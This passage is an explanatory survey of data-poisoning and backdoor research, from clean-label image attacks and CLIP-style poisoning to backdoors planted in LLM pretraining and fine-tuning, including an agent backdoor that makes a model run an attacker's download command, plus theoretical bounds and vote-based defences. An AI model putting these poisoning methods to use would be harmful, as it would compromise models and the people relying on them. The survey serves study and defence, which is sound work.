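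The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it was bound to fit every example, including the poisoned one. When the researchers trained all the layers, a single poisoned image no longer moved the boundary, because the network could adjust its features until that image was back among its own class. With about 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

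Networks trained from scratch were even harder to poison, and some researchers had concluded that neural networks resisted poisoning better than other methods. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label success against such networks, but its method required a lot of computation. Later that year, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) reduced the computation enough to make the attack practical on ImageNet. Training on the poisoned images moved the network's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the chosen image with a wrong label would have, although the chosen image never appeared in the training data. Poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet, around 600 images, made the network give the chosen image the attacker's label in 80% of trials.

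### Why lowering overall accuracy is harder

An attacker could also try to make a network worse at everything, but this has worked poorly against deep networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite an attack from the previous year that added 3% poisoned data and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points on MNIST and 5.54 points on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues measured about the same loss as the CIFAR-10 figure from unintentional human errors in 9% of labels. The deliberate poison was therefore perhaps three times as harmful per example, which is little extra harm for the effort, and a developer who tests the network may well notice the loss.

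Tsipras and colleagues attribute this resistance to memorization. A large network can fit strange examples individually with little change to its other predictions, whereas a simple model has to move its whole decision boundary to fit them.

Lu and colleagues add a mathematical reason. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at some particular bad set of parameters. Training stops there only if the average corrections from clean and poisoned data cancel:

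$$(1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,g_{\text{poison}} = 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the poisoned share of the combined data. The worse the parameters are for the clean data, the harder the clean examples tend to push back. The researchers show that in logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, one poisoned example can contribute at most about 0.28 along the relevant direction, however extreme it is. If the clean examples push back with an average strength of 0.014, the attacker needs at least $0.014/0.28$, or 5 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, whatever poison they choose.

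They also compared poisoning with changing a network's parameters directly. A direct change lowered accuracy on MNIST by almost 25 points, even though it altered the parameters less than the 3% poison had. A very bad network can therefore have parameters close to those of a good one, but it is difficult to produce such a network through training data. A backdoor largely avoids this difficulty because no clean example contains the trigger, so clean data barely counteract it.

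### Larger models and models that combine images with text

CLIP-style models learn to match images with captions collected from the web, without paid annotators. Poisoning them generally takes a far smaller share of bad examples than poisoning ordinary classifiers. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added three poisoned pairs to a dataset of three million, and the resulting model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million, the attack worked 20% of the time. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs was enough to plant a backdoor. Attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the data, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), although the experiments with faces and CIFAR-10 show that some need much less.

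Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary text, so an attacker can do more than cause a wrong label. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of 12 attacks, tested whether a trigger could make a model refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to its answer, ignore its safety rules, confuse one concept with another, or describe a picture that wasn't there. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on about 20,000 examples, about 1% of them poisoned. Both models have seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

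| Trigger | Refusal, LLaVA | Refusal, Qwen | Describing another picture, LLaVA | Describing another picture, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the question | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Small patch in the image | 0% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 97.3% | 64.3% | 93.8% | 72.2% |
| Text and patch together | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The small patch, the classic trigger from 2017, almost completely failed. Text triggers worked nearly every time, except when the aim was to confuse two concepts, where they succeeded in 18% to 78% of cases. The researchers suggest that these models respond more to text than to visual details. They also kept the image-processing part of the model fixed during this training, as developers commonly do, which may have made a small visual signal harder to learn.

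Raising the poison rate to 5% while training the same parts of LLaVA changed the results. The patch then caused a refusal 99.3% of the time and made the model describe the wrong picture 59.5% of the time. Testing at only one poison rate can therefore make a trigger look either harmless or reliable.

Li and colleagues warn in their survey that signals in an image and a text that look harmless separately could trigger harmful behaviour together. In *BackdoorVLM*, most models trained on such a combination learned to respond to the text and nearly ignored the image. However, in one attack that aimed to make LLaVA confuse two concepts, the text alone worked 23% of the time, the image alone 10%, and both together 36%, so the model had learned something from the combination.

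Clean performance was again a poor indicator of poisoning. Scores on questions about images were about 1.5 points lower than before fine-tuning, whichever attack the researchers used. They didn't report results for a model fine-tuned on clean data alone, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop.

### How realistic the experiments are

The most systematic criticism comes from Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. They rebuilt four attacks that use supposedly clean-label poison, and these succeeded 69% to 92% of the time under conditions close to the original ones. Data augmentation, which most developers use, cut one attack's success rate from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Switching to a more common type of network cut a third attack's rate from 69% to 18%. Some of the "clean" images were also visibly distorted, including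 a cat that was no longer recognisable.

This is a serious problem for those four attacks, but attackers can prepare for normal training conditions. In one of Geiping and colleagues' tests, data augmentation cut the success rate from 100% to 33%, and designing the attack for augmentation raised it back to 91%. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, with 1% of the training images poisoned, four older attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against any of three networks. The newer attack reached 45% against the type of network used to prepare it and 8% against the least similar one, or 35% when it was prepared on several types.

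Poisoning was much less successful against a commercial system. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains networks without revealing their design. In all five runs, the attacker's label was among the network's top five answers for the chosen image, but it came first only once.

Critics can also point to the small datasets. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have tens of thousands of tiny images, and BadNets used 8,612 pictures of traffic signs. Later successes on ImageNet and on 15 million captioned images answer much of this criticism, but LAION-400M is more than 25 times the size of that captioned set. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success could depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the poison rate stayed the same, so poison rates from small experiments are an unreliable guide to large ones.

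The earliest work could fairly be criticised for its high poison rates. Gu and colleagues' backdoor in MNIST worked with 10% poison, but they had little reason to look for the minimum, since their attacker controlled the whole training set. When Tsipras and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, 0.15% was enough. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data planted a backdoor in a CLIP-style model, and an attacker could have controlled the same share of LAION-400M cheaply by buying expired domains. The experiment doesn't prove that this would have produced a working backdoor, because it used a much smaller dataset.

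The evidence on physical triggers is weaker. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on one real stop sign, and their network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues photographed five people wearing real glasses from five angles. With sunglasses as the trigger, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work on every photograph of two of the people, but it still failed on some photographs of the other three with 200. Reading glasses worked less well. These experiments, on one sign and five people, show that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it would work in rain, at night or from a moving car. This limitation doesn't apply to attackers who upload a file directly, or to attacks on a chosen image that need no trigger.

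Finally, many experiments assume that the attacker can choose the labels. Clean-label attacks do not need this assumption, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes them as far harder to detect than attacks with wrong labels. The assumption is more realistic for models trained on web data than it was for CIFAR-10. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of backdoors in vision-language models, notes that developers of these models often rely on web crawling or outside labelling companies. Anyone who publishes an image on the web can usually write its caption too, and the caption serves as the label for a CLIP-style model.

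## Experiments with poisoned text in language models

Experiments with images usually report the amount of poison an attack needs as a share of the training data. A share can be misleading for language models, because 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can be hundreds of millions of tokens, and few attackers could plant that much. In October 2025, however, a large experiment found that the share of poisoned text hardly affected whether one simple backdoor worked.

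### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data and ran every combination three times.

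The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the text that a model wrote with and without the trigger. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Random tokens are much less predictable than prose, so gibberish scores far higher. The researchers treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

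With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000. The table compares this with what an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the data, the share Yiming Zhang and colleagues used in a 2024 experiment.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
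|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Models also learned the backdoor after seeing roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they saw in between. Clean text did little to counteract the trigger, just as clean photographs do little to counteract a trigger in an image.

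To check that this wasn't limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. When the researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

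### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

Because attacks need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, large models are not protected by their size. If attacks needed a fixed share, an attacker would have to plant 22 times as much text to poison the 13-billion-parameter model as the smallest one. A larger training set also draws on more websites, so the attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents.

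Poisoned text is also harder to find in larger datasets. It makes up about one token in 29,000 of the smallest model's training data and one in 620,000 of the largest's. On the largest dataset, a filter that caught all the poison and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean text would remove 260 million clean tokens along with 420,000 poisoned ones. A developer might well accept that loss, but nobody could check that much flagged text by hand.

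The result covers a 22-fold range in the amount of training data at the recommended ratio. Claiming that 250 documents would still be enough among trillions of tokens would be an extrapolation.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment at the fine-tuning stage, where the attacker might be a contractor who writes some of the examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests in general but comply when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The researchers fitted this curve to the attack success rate (ASR), with $n$ training examples of which $\beta$ were poisoned:

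$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit their data about as well, so the curve summarizes the range they tested but is unreliable beyond it.

The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the backdoor that switches to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number needed depended strongly on the learning rate. On the smallest dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest setting. The number is therefore nearly constant only when the training settings are fixed, and an outside attacker wouldn't know which settings the developer used.

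### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack than one that produces gibberish, which a user would notice at once. They built agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands, and tried to make the trigger produce a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice.

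In their threat model, the attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text, up to 0.1% of the total, and doesn't know the model's design or how the developer will train it later. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model then went through three more stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

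The experiments tested both rare and ordinary strings as triggers. A rare string never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary string can turn up in the user's own request, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the agent is in use. The table gives results after all three clean stages, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Ordinary string, 32 tries | Range over three training runs | Ordinary string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
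|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The higher figures come from giving the model each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times and counting a prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. The researchers counted this way because a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is fair for judging the danger to a company with thousands of users, but the single-try figures are the right ones for estimating the chance that one particular request goes wrong and for comparing with most other attack success rates.

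Comparing the two measures also shows that the backdoor worked unevenly. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a 10.9% chance of producing the command on every try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed for $1-0.891^{32}$, or about 98%, of prompts. The measured figure was 51.9%, so the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and certain training runs.

These results are for the more effective of two poisoned-document designs. With the other design, the largest model reached only 3.2% in 32 tries with the ordinary string. An attacker who can't test the finished agent might not know which design to choose.

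The poisoning would not have been noticeable in normal use. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and models trained without poison never produced it.

### The same amount of poison, with different results

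The 92.7% result needed far more poison than the 250 documents of the earlier study. At the 0.1% rate, the poison came to 100 million tokens, in roughly half a million short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, and the lowest at which the 4-billion-parameter model still produced the malicious command was 0.0005% of its 100 billion tokens. The two studies can then be compared directly:

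$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

$$0.000005 \times 100{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

With about 420,000 poisoned tokens, the trigger reliably produced gibberish. With about 500,000, the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. The 1.4% figure comes from one training run with the rare string. A run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so chance clearly affects numbers this small.

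In the agent study, the 500,000 tokens came from 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. Five further runs, covering all three model sizes, used only 250 such documents, and the attack failed every time. Those 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, so these runs are not a failed replication of the earlier result. They do show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor in every model.

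The goals differed too. A model can produce gibberish just by abandoning its normal behaviour, while the agents had to reproduce one exact command in a suitable place. Souly and colleagues also measured their main result straight after pretraining, whereas the agents had been through three more stages of training.

### False facts without a trigger

An attacker who wants to spread a falsehood doesn't need a trigger, because the aim is to mislead everyone who asks. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack. They planted false medical claims in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, replacing 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk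 of medically harmful answers, and standard medical benchmarks didn't distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, using about 2,000 articles, and the models produced 4.8% more harmful content. They used roughly twice as much poison as the gibberish experiment did, but the effect was much weaker. A small increase could still matter in medicine because it affects ordinary questions from patients and doctors.

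Training on a false fact can also do damage that a direct question doesn't reveal. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on statements that named the wrong capital for certain countries, using 1,000 per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

The researchers then asked each model yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four listed cities, and a fixed rule used seven such answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matching training on true statements. But it picked the correct capital 3.3 to 26.4 points less often, with a drop for every model, because contradictory answers often led it to a third city. With half as many false statements, the models passed the direct test for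 some countries, but their yes-or-no answers still led to wrong picks.

In the same study, Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on real Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The model then mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some of those accounts repeated the false story without the false number, so checking only for the number would have missed them.

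Both experiments used high concentrations of poisoned text. The misleading posts made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training, about 18 times the highest poison rate in the agent experiment. The results therefore show what false text can do once a model has learned it, but they are little help in estimating how much an attacker would need to publish.

### What clean training removes

Developers train a model a great deal after any poison has gone in, which might remove its effect. In one of several tests of this, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the trigger almost always made it switch to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the poison had been distributed. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate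 close to zero.

The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 were enough to bring it below 30%. This training countered the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, whereas a developer would have to guess what an attacker wanted. Some goals are easy to guess, such as making a model comply with harmful requests, which every large developer already trains models to refuse.

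The agent backdoor, by contrast, became more effective after clean fine-tuning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary string worked on only 30.2% of prompts before fine-tuning, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It worked on 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining could therefore have underestimated the danger.

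Two differences probably explain why this backdoor lasted. The poison was about 240 times as large as in the gibberish experiment, and the later training presumably included no examples that paired the trigger with a harmless command. A backdoor's goal also affects whether it lasts. Souly and colleagues report that in the 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, gibberish backdoors survived clean fine-tuning, but backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

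Planted opinions seem to fade more easily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, again without a trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the models chose the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference fell to 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

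Correcting a falsehood that a model has learned may not undo all its effects. Tian and Rizoiu report that further training on the true capitals restored the models' direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often as models grow, while Souly and colleagues found that it took about the same number of poisoned documents to attack models of every size. The results are compatible because the two teams held different things fixed. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so only model size changed. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the larger models were also trained on far more clean text.

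A larger model generally learns more from each example, which should help the attacker, while additional clean text may dilute the poison slightly. If both are true, the effects could roughly cancel when a developer increases model size and data together, leaving the number of poisoned documents needed about the same. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Their experiments would also have missed a moderate advantage for larger models, because they tested only three amounts of poison and even the smallest models were far past the threshold at 250 documents.

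The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker than it appears from the averages. For the ordinary string, the ranges of the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models overlap, and only the largest model is clearly separate. Some extra runs showed the opposite pattern. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% in 32 tries, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion reached 0.8%. These were single runs, and the difference could be due to chance or to the extra clean text diluting the poison.

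Larger models sometimes did better against falsehoods and opinions planted without a trigger. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models, but they tested only 20 comparisons for each pair of companies, so differences of 2 or 3 points are unreliable. In the experiment with false capitals, the false choice became 14.4 points more common in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 3.1 points more common in one with 3 billion. Unlike a secret trigger, a false capital contradicts what the model has already learned, and a larger model may have seen the true capital so often, and in so many contexts, that a single repeated falsehood has less effect.

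Random corruption that serves no particular goal is a separate case. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much it raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate. Both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. A higher $C$ means more harm at any given rate, but a higher $a$ means that the harm shrinks faster as the rate falls. Larger models could therefore suffer more from heavy corruption and less from the tiny amounts that an outsider could plant.

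### How far this is from a real attack

The largest model poisoned during pretraining in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent has 4 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, in which DFRLab found memorized propaganda, is about 31 times as large as that model and 100 times as large as the agent. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, since the success rate was still rising at the largest size they tested. Their concern is reasonable, but it is based on only three model sizes. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase that emphasises high-quality text, and nobody knows how this affects planted behaviour.

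The planted behaviours (gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command) were simple and easy to learn and measure. A backdoor that made a programming agent add subtle security flaws suited to each project would be more useful to an attacker, but Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that poisoning can plant one as durably as these simple behaviours.

All the pretraining experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get it past crawlers and filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing this through comments on public web pages, using an archive of crawled pages and one openly published set of filters. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training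 data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which automated posting could manage. Getting through the half a million documents behind the 92.7% result would take attempts on nearly 400 million pages. Even the lower figure is optimistic for the attacker, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

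Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

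## Theory: how much corruption learning can withstand

Human errors in 9% of CIFAR-10 labels lowered a network's accuracy by about 5 points, yet networks still learned to classify MNIST digits with 100 random labels for every clean one. Much of the difference depends on how the errors arise. With ten classes, a learner can in principle tolerate random errors in almost 90% of its labels. But if an adversary chooses the worst possible examples for about 9% or more of the data, no learner can guarantee 90% accuracy.

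### Random errors

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $p$, and the wrong labels spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. Among many photographs of huskies, a share $1-p$ keep the label "husky", and each wrong label appears on a share $p/(K-1)$. "Husky" remains the most common label as long as

$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

When labelling errors are random and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the share of wrong labels that learning can withstand has a limit of 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At the limit, an example is equally likely to have any label, whatever its true class, so the labels carry no information.

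The same limit holds for ambiguous photographs. If $c_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for some photograph, its probability among the noisy labels is

$$q_k = \frac{p}{K-1} + \Big(1 - \frac{pK}{K-1}\Big)c_k$$

A blurred photograph might show a husky with probability 70% and a wolf with probability 30%. With ten classes and 60% noise, the label probabilities become 30% for "husky", 16.7% for "wolf" and 6.7% for each other label. The noise brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order, because it multiplies the differences between them by $1 - pK/(K-1)$, which is positive as long as the noise rate $p$ is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes. A learner that knew the noisy probabilities exactly would therefore give the same answers as one that knew the true ones.

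*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks can reach this limit without any correction for the noise. The theorem covers "consistent" networks, whose estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the training set grows. The error rate of these networks approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. An earlier proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, for networks trained with early stopping, covered noise only up to $1/(4(K-1))$, or 2.8% for ten classes.

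The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no sufficient number of examples, but a rough calculation shows that the number needed rises steeply with noise. At 80% noise, the right label appears on 20% of similar photographs and each wrong one on 8.9%. Separating these shares by two standard errors takes about 90 photographs. At 89% noise, the shares are 11% and 9.9%, and separating them takes about 6,800.

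A network that has memorized its training labels also no longer gives useful probability estimates, because it assigns a probability near 1 to every recorded label. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment with 80% noise, test accuracy collapsed late in training, although the noise was below the limit throughout. Priebe and colleagues' networks got worse only slowly until the noise was close to the limit. They note that very large networks can be consistent too, but only with suitable training settings, including the number of steps. Below the limit, the labels still contain the information, but how much of it a network recovers depends on the training method.

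### Errors that favour one class

If a fraction $p$ of wolves are mislabelled, all as "husky", the correct label is the most common one only while $1-p > p$, or $p < 1/2$. Having more classes no longer raises this limit. If annotators label 55% of wolves as huskies, a network with unlimited data will learn to call wolves huskies. Priebe and colleagues tested this by moving a share of each class's labels to the next class, and found that networks could tolerate the noise up to the 50% limit.

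Unequal error rates can do harm well below 50%, though only to ambiguous photographs. Suppose annotators label 30% of wolves as huskies and 10% of huskies as wolves. A photograph that shows a husky with probability $h$ then gets the label "husky" with probability

$$0.9h + 0.3(1-h) = 0.3 + 0.6h$$

This exceeds one half once $h$ exceeds one third. For any photograph with $h$ between one third and one half, even a learner with unlimited data would answer "husky" when "wolf" is more likely. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 bound by Gábor Lugosi for two classes with error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both below one half. The learner's error can grow by a factor of at most

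$$1 + \frac{2|\alpha-\beta|}{1-2\max(\alpha,\beta)}$$

which is 2 in this example. A developer who knows the two rates can undo the distortion, but usually has to estimate them from the same noisy data.

### An adversary who chooses the examples

The classic result on deliberate corruption comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, published in 1993. In their model, each training example is honest with probability $1-\eta$. With probability $\eta$, an adversary supplies whatever example it likes, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of what the learner has seen so far. Kearns and Li proved that for almost any learning task, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once

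$$\eta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%.

In a simplified version of their proof, 1,000 honest photographs include 100 of a rare white animal, and nothing in the other 900 reveals whether it is a husky or a wolf. The attacker adds 100 more photographs of the animal with the opposite label. The learner now has 100 photographs with each label, and would have the same data if the attacker's labels were the correct ones. It can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error on 10% of honest photographs. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%.

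Once corruption reaches the limit, collecting more data doesn't help, because the adversary's share stays the same. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing a corruption rate $\Delta$ below the limit needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ examples, so halving the distance to the limit quadruples this minimum.

Kearns and Li also show that if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$ and the sample is large enough, a learner that picks the rule disagreeing with the fewest examples will very probably succeed. For an error of 10%, this covers corruption below 2.5%. But finding that rule can take impractically long, and nobody has shown that ordinary network training would find it.

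These bounds are a poor guide to typical training, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible task, including one in which a tenth of the inputs have nothing in common with the rest. Annotators' mistakes also don't all fall on the examples where they would do the most harm. When an attacker adds 3% poison, the worst-case error is at least 3%. The attack cited by Lu and colleagues added that much and lowered networks' accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on MNIST and by more on CIFAR-10. The larger loss is possible because real networks are not ideal learners.

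The bounds also don't capture most of the danger from backdoors, because they limit the total error on ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. The 250 documents that created a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model were 0.00016% of its training data, a share far too small to matter in Kearns and Li's formula for any realistic $\varepsilon$.

### A guarantee by majority vote

A developer can still get a guarantee for individual predictions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding an example doesn't move the others. The method also fixes the order of the data and the random choices in training, so an unchanged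 part always produces the same network. Adding or removing one example therefore changes at most one vote.

Suppose there are 250 parts and a photograph gets 140 votes for "wolf", 60 for "husky" and 50 for other classes. For each network the attacker corrupts, one vote can move from "wolf" to "husky", which reduces the lead of 80 by two. After $m$ corrupted networks the count is at worst $140-m$ to $60+m$, so "husky" can't draw level before

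$$m = \frac{140-60}{2} = 40$$

The answer is safe against 40 additions or removals if ties go to "wolf", and against 39 if they go to "husky". Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. So the guarantee covers 20 alterations in the first case and 19 in the second.

The developer doesn't need to find the poison or know what it looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool networks trained on clean data. For a backdoor, the developer counts the networks' votes on the photograph with the trigger on it.

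The drawback is that each network learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi report these results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The last two columns are for a second version of the method, which protects only against changed labels.

| Parts | Accuracy, any poison | Guarantee for the median image | Accuracy, changed labels only | Guarantee for the median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
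| 50 | 70.2% | 9 additions or removals | 90.9% | 25 labels |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 additions or removals | 90.3% | 124 labels |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 labels |

With 250 parts, each network trains on about 200 images and classifies only 35% of test images correctly on its own, so votes are usually much closer than 140 to 60. Real attacks also use many more than nine additions or removals. The clean-label backdoor in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* altered 75 images. Accuracy stays near 90% in the second version because the images are trustworthy, so every network can learn features from all 50,000 and needs its own part only for the labels.

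This trade-off may be hard to avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to be accurate, a training set of $N$ examples can withstand only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. Voting over parts would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its networks learned from as few examples as possible. Better protection would require learners that need less data.

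In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a pretrained language model with one billion parameters, each on a different 100 of 50,000 examples of an agent choosing a software tool. The copies then voted on which tool to use. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the examples to force a particular wrong choice. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although enough processors in parallel would bring it back down. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor planted in pretraining would be in all 500 copies, and they could all vote for the attacker's choice.

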